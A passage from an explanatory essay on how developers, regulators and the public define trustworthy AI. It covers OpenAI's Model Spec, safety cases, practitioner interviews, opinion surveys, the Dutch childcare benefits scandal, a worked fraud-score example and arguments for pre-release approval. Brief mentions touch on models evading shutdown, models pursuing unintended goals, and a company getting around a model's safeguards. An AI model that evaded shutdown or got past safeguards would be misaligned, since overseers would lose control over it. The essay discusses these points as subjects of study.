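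Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and accountability in 12, but reliability and safety in only three each. So how researchers define trustworthy AI depends heavily on which researchers one asks. The two sets of figures also reflect how the reviewers found their papers. Any author who writes "our method produces reliable results" adds to the count for reliability, whereas people submit to AIES and FAccT because they care about ethics.

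Of the 43 papers, 34 offered no explicit check, either in principle or in real use, that a system had the property in question. Five of the other nine used surveys, which are better at showing what people think of a system than what it does. The ethics researchers define trustworthy AI more broadly than the engineers do, but they have mostly not worked out how to tell whether a system meets their definition.

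Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it". They mean the few companies that control much of AI development, the countries that set international norms, and technical experts whose knowledge counts for more than the experience of the people affected. The review can't prove this, because it counted themes and methods rather than tracing anyone's influence. But it does describe one plausible way that power works. Users depend on providers for information about a product's weaknesses, and a provider that publicised them would lose sales. A hospital may therefore learn much more about the tests its software passed than about those nobody ran.

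### Behaviour as the definition

People use chatbots for everything from recipes to legal disputes, which makes it hard to list the right answers, so the companies behind frontier models have begun to describe the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's description, the Model Spec, as a formal framework for model behaviour, meant partly to let more people understand AI and help shape it.

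OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover, and so have to understand what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

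In one example in the Spec, a user asks for help with an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. The Spec also tells models to support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down.

The Spec resembles the "contracts" that Jacovi and colleagues described, since the public can learn from it what to expect and testers can check models against it. OpenAI put together a set of prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in an earlier version (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). But OpenAI writes the Spec and can amend it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noticed that the October version moved a rule about controlling side effects from a level that nobody outside OpenAI can override to one that users can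 override. Users had no vote on this change, though it may make little practical difference.

A specification also describes what a company is aiming for, which may differ from what it has built. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people are using "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as the German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Mowshowitz writes that the Spec consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. A rule against evading shutdown is fairly easy to test, because a tester can try to shut the model down and see what it does. Good character is much harder to test for, but it might help in a situation that no rule anticipated. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do when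 two of the five values really conflict.

Companies also publish test results, often in a "model card", a short document that reports how a model performed under various conditions and what it is meant for. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, consider such documents essential but incomplete, because they can report a shortcoming without telling developers how to fix it. A company also needs an argument to establish whether a score, such as 94% on a safety test, is high enough, because the score alone doesn't show this.

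### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long used them in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Zhou and Chen use the broader term "assurance case", which can also cover security, fairness and other requirements, and define it as a collection of claims, arguments and evidence. For the skin-cancer software, a safety case could go as follows:

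1. The provider states a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. "The software is safe" is too vague. "The software is acceptably safe as a second reader of photographs in this hospital's dermatology clinics" names the job, the place and the people involved.
2. The provider gives an argument for the claim, usually by asking what could cause harm and breaking the claim into smaller ones. The software might miss a melanoma, a tired dermatologist might follow a wrong answer, or an update might make the software worse. The argument is that the hospital can use the software safely if the provider and hospital have dealt with each of these, and that the list leaves out nothing important.
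3. The provider attaches evidence to each smaller claim. For missed melanomas, this could be a trial with the hospital's own cameras, with separate results for dark skin. For tired dermatologists, it could be an experiment that plants wrong answers and counts how many the doctors catch. For updates, it could be a rule that every new version must pass the same tests before anyone uses it.

The main advantage of such a case over a list of test results is that a critic can see which claim each result supports. If the trial included only 12 patients with dark skin, the critic can see that gap and the claim it weakens. The main danger is that a tidy argument may omit a hazard nobody thought of. Zhou and Chen want ethics experts or regulators to check the evidence, and they note that a case needs updating when the data or the model's performance changes.

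The same structure works for frontier models, though the claims are more ambitious. A company might claim that releasing a model won't significantly help anyone build a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, citing tests of what the model knows, or that safeguards will stop people from getting at that knowledge, citing failed attempts to break them. Anthropic has also argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals is low. METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed that argument in October 2026.

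In a safety case, a system is trustworthy if there is a good enough argument that it is "acceptably safe". This standard is more demanding than a test score, but it does not specify what "acceptably safe" means or who decides. Laux and colleagues raised the same question about the AI Act.

### How practitioners reason

People who build software with AI tend to use a simpler definition. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in industries that included defence, banking, telecommunications and insurance. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing else. An architect of defence surveillance systems illustrated the last condition with software that works as expected but is also "talking to some secret server somewhere". *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a survey of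 software practitioners, found that they similarly emphasise correct function, security and usability, and often equate trust with reliability.

This definition is awkward for generative AI, which can give two different answers to the same question. Bosch and colleagues identified four ways of coping with that:

- Operational trust comes from results. The airline software developer pointed out that crews have long lived with schedules from algorithms they can't see into. What matters to him is measuring the outcome, which works best when mistakes come to light quickly.
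- Engineering trust comes from a disciplined process, with risk analysis, staged tests and checks before each step. A telecommunications architect added that the AI that writes code should be separate from the AI that writes the guardrails, just as programmers should not be the only people who test their own work.
- Statistical trust accepts some variation and asks whether results stay within an agreed margin. The defence architect was content for an AI agent to try 100 times, provided that it reached a good answer fast enough.
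- Containment treats the model as untrusted and puts the safeguards around it. A bank might let an AI system draft a payment but give it no means of sending one.

Several of these people have little trust in the AI model itself. One, who relies on human checks and quality gates, said, "I don't trust AI at all." An architect of driver-assistance systems, whose target is no more than one failure in 100 million hours, said the industry lacks the methods to show such reliability. Builders who trust their own systems often do so because they trust the checks they have put around the model. They chose those checks, watched them catch mistakes and know what the system is supposed to do. A consultant on underwater vehicles said engineers build confidence step by step, after which "that trust will be there".

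That confidence can persist after the evidence for it no longer applies. The same consultant recalled engineers who gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. It went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency stop. The earlier tests had been sound, but they had covered a less autonomous version of the vehicle. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), like Laux and colleagues, treats trustworthiness as something that must be maintained. It also cites evidence that developers' initial trust varies with their experience, role and values.

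Builders may also trust a system because they draw its boundary narrowly. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who design, develop, market or sell AI agents, and gave them dilemmas set in manufacturing, such as scheduling software that might disadvantage some workers. They had expected answers in terms of values such as fairness and privacy, which practitioners and the public had ranked differently in a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues. Most interviewees rarely mentioned such values. Instead, they reasoned in one of three ways, and usually stuck to it:

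- Some put the customer first and stressed legality and the customer's right to choose. One engineer compared an AI agent with note-taking software and asked whether the software would be at fault if he used it to plan a robbery.
- Some looked for a design solution, such as a feedback mechanism or a human who makes the final decision.
- Some appealed to ethics beyond the law. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said a product manager.

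An engineer who reasons in the first way can consider scheduling software trustworthy even if a factory uses it to force out parents of young children, because the provider delivered a lawful tool that worked as described. To the parents, the tool and the factory's use of it are the same thing. The study used 11 interviews and invented dilemmas, so it can't show how common each type is, or whether people reason the same way when a real contract is at stake. It does suggest that a company's definition of trustworthiness depends partly on who takes part in defining it.

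Practitioners also buy AI from others, and are more suspicious when they do. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, most with technical experience, a label for AI models that looked like the energy label on a washing machine. One participant called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Participants' trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, and they disagreed about whether providers should be allowed to certify themselves.

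### Do developers define trustworthiness as whatever they can measure?

A critic could say that developers define trustworthiness as the properties they already knew how to measure. The publication counts are consistent with this criticism, since reliability is easier to test than accountability and gets far more attention. So is the practice of grading hiring software against past decisions, which are the data developers have. Developers would also have a commercial reason to prefer a definition that their products already meet.

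Some evidence counts against the critic's view. OpenAI chose "care" and "human agency" as values for its Spec, and neither has an obvious test. Measurement can also expose problems that well-meaning developers would miss. People didn't know that some skin-cancer software works badly on dark skin until somebody measured its accuracy separately for different skin tones.

Developers can reply that nobody can engineer or audit a property without measuring it. If a company promises that its chatbot respects human agency but can't tell whether a new version does so more or less than the old one, its engineers can't improve the chatbot and outsiders can't catch the company breaking its promise. This is a good argument against vague principles, which are common. Zhou and Chen cite a finding that 75% of ethical frameworks for AI contain only general principles with very little detail.

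But the reply equates measuring with checking. Without scoring accountability, an auditor can check whether a rejected applicant has someone to complain to, whether that person can reverse the decision, and whether anyone has ever had one reversed. Canada's rule that a named official answers for each government system is easy to audit and has nothing to do with the software's performance. Safety cases can include this kind of evidence alongside test results.

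The objection is therefore strongest against developers who report only the properties they can score and leave readers to assume that the rest are fine. Mehrotra and colleagues propose requiring developers to explain why they chose particular properties and metrics, and how they weighted them. The developer of the hiring software would then have to admit that "accurate" means agreeing with the employer's previous managers, and an applicant could dispute that definition.

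## What do users and affected people count as trustworthy?

Users mostly ask whether a tool is worth using. Affected people also ask who decided to use it on them and what they can do when it is wrong. The same person can be in both groups. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can judge the result and stop using the chatbot if the recipe is bad, but someone whose benefit claim goes through a fraud model can do neither, and often doesn't know the model exists.

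### Why do people use AI more than they trust it?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, with some funding from the consultancy KPMG. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), they report that 66% regularly chose to use AI but only 46% were willing to trust it. Their definition of trust is close to Mayer and colleagues' and includes relying on a system's output or giving it information. In every country, people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society, so a developer who publishes a better accuracy score is addressing what people doubt least.

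Countries with higher AI use also tend to have higher trust in it. In emerging economies, 80% of people used AI regularly and 57% trusted it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. But in the United States, use has recently grown while trust has not. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

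That fall is small, and the figure is still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Trust has therefore mostly stagnated in the population as a whole. Among adults under 30, however, Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young people are also among the keenest users of AI.

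This is partly because the questions are about different uses of AI. Someone can be happy to use ChatGPT to write a job application and still object when the employer uses AI to reject it. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI alone decide whom to hire, lend to, admit to college or release on parole, or who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these decisions, about half wanted no AI at all.

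People also use things they don't trust when mistakes do little harm or when they have little choice. Nearly a third of employed Americans told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires AI. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Daily use doesn't necessarily reassure people, since 48% of daily users said AI worried them. In the global survey, 43% had experienced or witnessed harm from AI, such as inaccurate results or a loss of privacy.

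Experience does not reliably teach people when to trust AI. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct and all respondents averaged 48%, about the score expected from random guessing. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. A product's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its users have judged it well.

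### Different groups fear different systems

National averages hide the views of the people with most at stake. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI. It recruited extra people who were Black or Asian, had low incomes or had few digital skills, because ordinary surveys reach too few people in these groups to analyse them separately.

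Among the public, 91% thought police use of facial recognition was beneficial, but 39% were also concerned about it. Concern was higher among Black (57%) and Asian (52%) respondents. More than 60% of each group worried that the technology would lead to false accusations, compared with 54% of the public.

Both groups were more likely than the public to think chatbots such as ChatGPT beneficial (80% compared with 63%), so a general dislike of technology can't explain this. A likelier explanation is that they expect to suffer more of the mistakes. The institute cites research in which facial recognition classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. If a police system has that flaw, a Black woman who trusts it less than her white neighbour does may be judging its reliability more accurately. The exact percentages are uncertain, however, because the survey included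 only 198 Black respondents.

People on low incomes were less likely than better-off people to think that the benefits of most systems outweighed their concerns, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. The institute suggests that poorer people may fear unfair decisions about welfare benefits and loans, though it did not test this. However, people on low incomes were slightly less concerned than average about chatbots.

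The gap between exposure to AI and awareness of it is widest in welfare benefits. Only 18% of the public had heard of AI for assessing welfare claims, compared with 93% for driverless cars. After the survey described the welfare systems, 59% of all respondents and 71% of Black respondents were concerned about them.

In two experiments in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), benefit claimants and other people chose between a public servant and an AI program that decided faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons 5. Claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by about six points on a 100-point scale in both countries. In a third experiment, where people chose between AI programs, claimants cared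 about accuracy roughly as much as other people did but cared much less about speed.

A six-point difference is modest. More troubling, people who did not claim benefits overestimated how keen claimants were on AI. British participants did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, and those who knew a claimant did no measurably better. British claimants, however, guessed everyone else's views about right. Claimants made up only a fifth of the representative American sample, so a government that followed the average view would mostly be following people the system would never assess.

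### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced a childcare allowance in 2005. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet had rejected advice to let officials depart from the rules in cases of extreme hardship. The cabinet argued, in effect, that the tax administration had so many benefits to pay that it should process them mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt this.

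In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had been claiming other Dutch benefits from fake addresses, and politicians demanded a harder line on fraud. The tax administration began using a "risk classification model" to pick out suspect applications for childcare allowance. The inquiry and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describe what could then happen to a family:

1. The model compared the parents' application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators, and gave it a risk score. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.
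2. If the score was high, a civil servant checked the application by hand. The civil servant could not see what had produced the score.
3. The tax administration suspended the allowance and asked for more evidence. Parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer.
4. If officials found an error, such as a missing signature or a partly unpaid contribution, they could demand the whole year's allowance back. The inquiry called this the "all or nothing" approach.
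5. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, and the parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. A family that had received €12,000 would owe €500 a month. Families who couldn't pay risked losing their cars and homes.

The tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the money every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Amnesty argued that this rewarded officials for seizing money whether or not the accusations were correct.

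NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authorities were up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks. The Dutch data protection authority had already concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

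The algorithm was only one cause of the harm. A separate team investigated childcare agencies and stopped the allowances of all their customers at once, before anyone had looked at the individual parents. Legislators passed the rigid law, and for years the courts upheld a harsher reading of it than the text required. The model was designed to detect inaccurate applications, which officials then treated as fraud. Honest families would have gone into debt even if the model had found every missing signature without error.

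The case also shows that human review can be of little use. A civil servant reviewed the applications the model selected, but a reviewer who doesn't know why a family scored highly can't tell whether the score is reasonable.

Repairing the harm has taken longer than the harshest form of the policy lasted. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but the highest administrative court ended the "all or nothing" approach only in October 2019. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the government had promised the families at least €30,000 each by the time it resigned in January 2021. Three years later, Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. One couple who had testified about the scandal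 were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), asked how this could have happened. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) quotes its conclusion: "A government that does not see people loses trust."

### What affected people ask for beyond accuracy

A Dutch parent with a high risk score needed to know that a model had flagged her and why, to get a wrong decision reversed, and to recover what she had lost. Surveys suggest that most people want these things too, along with some say in whether anyone uses such a system.

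Notice is the easiest safeguard to provide, and the other safeguards depend on it, because people can't contest a score they don't know exists. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of Americans wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Amnesty asked the Dutch government for a public register of the algorithms it uses, which would also help journalists and campaigners spot a problem before thousands of people had each discovered it on their own.

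To contest a decision, people need a reason they can answer and someone with the power to change the result. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, a way to appeal came second at 65%, behind laws and regulation at 72%. When the institute asked people to weigh explanations against accuracy, only 8% thought accuracy mattered more. The question was about automated decisions in general, and people might answer differently about a cancer scan. For a benefit claim, though, the preference makes good sense. If an official tells a parent that her contract lacks a signature, she can send in a signed copy, but she wouldn't know what to fix after a correct rejection with no explanation.

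However, Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that claimants could seek redress for an unfair rejection. The participants believed this, but it made no significant difference to whether they preferred the AI or the public servant. People may overstate how much an appeal would reassure them when a survey suggests it, or they may suspect that an appeal would take months when claimants need the money sooner. An agency should not expect an appeal form to increase people's trust. It should still offer one, because a working appeals process corrects mistakes and so makes the system more trustworthy, even if people don't trust it more.

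Redress means repairing the harm as well as reversing the decision. Amnesty objected to the fixed payment for Dutch families because it took no account of individual losses or discrimination. Many people who have suffered no such harm also want somebody to pay when things go wrong. When Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answer was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

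Finally, people want a say in whether the system is used at all. Half of the UK public told the Ada Lovelace Institute that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and only 27% felt that they did. In the Netherlands, campaigners went to court and stopped another welfare-fraud system, SyRI. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts that the judges saw a risk that SyRI would make biased links to low social status or an immigrant background, and struck down the legislation behind it. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and it comes after the system has been running.

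It is fair to ask how far this demand should go. Taxpayers have an interest in stopping fraud, and so do honest claimants, whose benefits politicians may cut if fraud is common. Few people would let suspected fraudsters veto fraud detection, but an agency can, without giving anyone a veto, consult claimants about which data it uses and what happens when someone is flagged.

### Do developers and the public disagree about values?

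Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure the differences between groups in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data for AI, and 175 AI practitioners. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values, rated some of the values in situations such as a bank's loan decisions, and said which should take priority when two conflicted.

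The public chose safety more often than any other value, with 76% putting it in their top five, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners were less likely than the public to choose safety or performance and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. But when both groups rated how much the values mattered in particular situations, practitioners rated most of them lower than the public did.

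Jakesch and colleagues estimated that political leaning explained about 27% of the difference between practitioners and the public over fairness. In the practitioner sample, 52% leaned liberal, twice the share among the public. Most of the practitioners had answered a call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the industry.

The public was almost evenly split on whether to prioritize fairness or performance when the two conflicted. Across the three groups, participants put performance first for medical diagnosis but fairness first for bank loans. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness. Like the experiments with benefit claimants, this result is a reason not to guess what affected people want.

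Other disagreements are about the future. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

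The survey measured expectations rather than trust, but it helps explain why the two groups can misunderstand each other. A developer who expects AI to transform science within four years will see both delay and danger differently from someone who expects a better search engine. The staff see more of the technology, but they also work for a company that profits from it, and we can't tell from the survey how much of their expectations comes from insight and how much from enthusiasm. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

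Developers and the public also share some worries. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives and feared that regulation would fall short.

### A fraud score that is 95% accurate

People can agree on all the figures for a system and still disagree about whether it is trustworthy. Suppose a benefits agency scores 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud. The score flags 90% of the fraudulent claimants (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the honest ones (its specificity).

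| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Honest** | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The score is right about 900 + 94,050 = 94,950 people, so it is about 95% accurate. But only 900 of the 5,850 people it flags, about 15%, are fraudulent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that cleared everyone would be 99% accurate without catching any fraud.

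The developer can reasonably be proud of the score, because the agency finds 900 frauds with it and would expect to find about 59 if it checked 5,850 claimants at random. The system is trustworthy, by the definition most practitioners gave, if it does this consistently and does nothing else.

A regulator applying the AI Act would look for documentation, logs, checks for bias in the data, and an official able to override a flag, and the system could pass. The Act doesn't limit how many honest people a system may flag, so the provider would have to judge whether flagging 4,950 was acceptable.

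Officials who use the score need to know that a flag is wrong more than five times out of six. An official who has heard only that the system is "95% accurate" may assume that a flagged claimant is almost certainly guilty. If she knows how often flags are wrong, she can treat one only as a reason to look at the file.

For an honest claimant, the system's trustworthiness depends almost entirely on what happens after it flags her. If an official quietly reviews her file and closes it, she loses only some privacy. If her payments stop and nobody will tell her why, the agency has done that to 4,950 honest people to catch 900 dishonest ones. She could reasonably call the system trustworthy only in the first case, even though the score is equally accurate in both.

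### Which disagreements could more evidence settle?

Some of the remaining questions about the fraud score are factual. A trial could show whether the specificity is still 95% on new claims, how often officials spot a false flag, and how long an appeal takes. The agency would also have to check a random sample of the people the score cleared to find out how many frauds it misses, because the 100 missed cases would otherwise go undetected.

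Who the 4,950 are is also a factual question. Suppose that 19,800 of the honest claimants were born abroad and that the score wrongly flags 10% of them, or 1,980 people. If it also flags 3.75% of the other 79,200, that adds 2,970. The total is still 4,950 and the specificity is still 95%, but an honest claimant born abroad is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one who wasn't. Neither the agency looking at the overall figure nor claimants looking at their own cases can see this difference, so somebody has to measure it.

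Even the disagreement about what claimants want is partly factual, because non-claimants are wrong about claimants' preferences. An agency can correct the mistake by asking claimants. By 2030, events should also settle the disagreement between Anthropic's staff and the public over Nobel-level discoveries.

People could still disagree about the score even if they all had the same figures. Suppose a stricter score would catch 700 frauds instead of 900 but flag only 990 honest people instead of 4,950. The agency would miss 200 more fraudulent claimants and spare 3,960 honest ones. More data could make these numbers more precise, but it wouldn't settle how many honest people the agency should be willing to flag to catch one more fraud. A finance minister and a single mother who depends on the payments may disagree about that even if both understand the figures.

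The use of nationality raises a similar problem. If including nationality had not improved the Dutch model, everyone could have agreed to drop it. But if it had made the model more accurate, an engineer who considered only accuracy would have kept it, while Amnesty would still have wanted to ban its use because it treats people as suspects for what others of the same nationality have done.

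## What are the arguments for establishing safety before deployment?

If a benefits agency learns that its fraud score is too strict only after flagging 4,950 honest claimants, it has in effect tested the score on those claimants. People who want safety established before deployment think this testing should happen earlier, and that a system should stay off the market until its provider can show good results. Most of their arguments are about evidence of safety, but the democratic argument is about who gets to decide.

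The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes an "approval gate" for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Developers would have to show that a model was safe enough before selling it, and outside auditors would check their evidence. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review that could block the release of a frontier model.

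### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Both proposals borrow from industries that already work this way. Before a clinical trial, a drug company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agree on which outcomes will count as success. The company then has to present its evidence at a series of reviews, and it can't sell the drug until it has passed them all. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market, whereas most software would stay on sale.

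Aviation regulators likewise approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and a nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses these two industries mainly to show what serious oversight costs. In 2023 it reported that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff, and that the Office for Nuclear Regulation had revenue of about £90 million and around 700 staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government office that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million, and companies submit their models voluntarily. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

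Sexton also cites cars, which are a weaker precedent because American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator doesn't approve each model before sale. This is closer to the internal check that the EU's AI Act allows many providers than to drug approval.

The precedents show that a large industry can operate under a requirement for approval before sale. It is less clear whether the method suits AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks FDA-style checks fit finished applications better than the models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. Advocates therefore also need arguments that apply to AI itself.

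### Some harms cannot be undone

The argument from irreversibility has three premises:

1. Some of the harm that AI could do is permanent, such as a death or an epidemic from an engineered virus.
2. Fixing a system after release helps only the people it hasn't yet harmed.
3. Checks before release could catch some of these harms.

Developers should therefore look for permanent harms before release and not count on fixing them later. Sexton worries most about biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks. He acknowledges that the catastrophes are still theoretical but says the cyber capabilities already exist.

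A release can be permanent, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Models that run on the provider's own computers are easier to withdraw. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions. Even when a release can be reversed, a suspension can't undo what people have already done with the model.

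The best objection is that waiting can do permanent harm too. If good skin-cancer software sits in a review for a year, some patients may die of melanomas that it would have caught. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't favour delay, and we have to compare the size and likelihood of the harms on each side. The argument is strongest when the worst outcome, such as a pandemic, is far worse than any harm a few months' delay could do. It gives little reason to hold back a tool for scheduling meetings, because people can correct most of its mistakes.

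### Those harmed often did not consent

It is usually wrong to expose people to a serious danger without their agreement, and wide deployment routinely does this. The Dutch parents didn't agree to be assessed by a fraud model, and someone who caught a virus that a stranger had designed with a chatbot's help wouldn't have agreed to that risk either. Because a provider can't ask everyone who might be affected, advocates conclude that somebody independent should at least confirm that the risk is small before deployment.

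A critic can answer that requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost every technology. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to each new model of car, for example. A safety test also doesn't establish consent, because it measures a risk without showing that anyone has agreed to it.

The argument does support a more modest claim, that systems people can't avoid should meet a stricter standard than systems they choose to use. A pre-release test can check whether a system meets that standard. But someone has to set the standard first, and the argument implies that the people who bear the risk should help set it.

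### Buyers cannot judge safety for themselves

Advocates want an expert to check each AI product before it goes on sale because providers otherwise have little reason to spend money on safety. Providers know much more than buyers about a system's faults, and buyers who can't tell which product is safer won't pay more for it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a similar problem can drive good used cars off the market. Buyers can't tell them from bad ones, so they won't pay extra for a good car, and owners of good cars stop selling.

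Parker (2025), who works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues in *Great (public) expectations* for establishing that AI is safe before public services deploy it. Parker writes that organisations can't properly examine the models they buy, and cites a study in which most family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. If the doctors are right, checks before sale could speed up adoption. That is plausible, though they might find another barrier once oversight was in place.

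Publishing test results would give buyers information they lack without giving anyone the power to block a product. This could work for a hospital with its own specialists. It would be less useful to a parent choosing an app for a child, and it wouldn't help a benefit claimant, who doesn't choose the product.

But an examiner may not be much better informed than the buyers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that regulators sometimes depend on the industry for expertise, which can lead them to see things as the industry does. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that AI companies have often paid the outside reviewers who assess them and have hired away their staff. He wants the companies to fund reviewers through an independent non-profit instead.

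### Competition rewards early release

Suppose two companies are about to release similar chatbots in a market worth €100 million in profit. If they release at the same time, they split the profit equally. If one releases first, it gets €70 million and the other gets €30 million. Safety testing costs €10 million and causes a delay. A company that skips testing expects to lose €20 million to compensation and lost customers. The table gives the profits in millions of euros, with company A's first.

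| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **A skips testing** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

A makes €10 million more by skipping the tests, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip them and each earns €30 million instead of the €40 million they could have earned if both had tested. A rule that made both companies test would leave both better off. It would also protect outsiders, whose losses don't appear in the table.

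Real companies seem to be in this position. Google, for example, planned to "recalibrate" its appetite for risk to keep up with OpenAI. In September 2026, according to Nguyen, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down. The companies in the table would say the same, since each would be willing to test if the other had to. But established companies may also want less competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that high compliance costs could keep out smaller developers and so benefit large ones.

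One alternative is to make harm more expensive for companies. If each company expected to lose €35 million by skipping the tests, it would earn more by testing, whether or not its rival did, and nobody would need to approve anything. This works only if victims can prove their case and the company can still pay when they do.

A harder objection is that a country's rule may not bind foreign competitors. If A has to test and a foreign rival doesn't, A's profit falls from €30 million to €20 million and the untested product gets most of the market. The White House argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. A country can partly solve this by applying its rule to everything sold there, as it does with imported medicines. That is much harder with models anyone can download, and Nguyen reports that institutions are already exploring the use of such models, mostly Chinese ones, for important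 decisions.

### Established technology is hard to change

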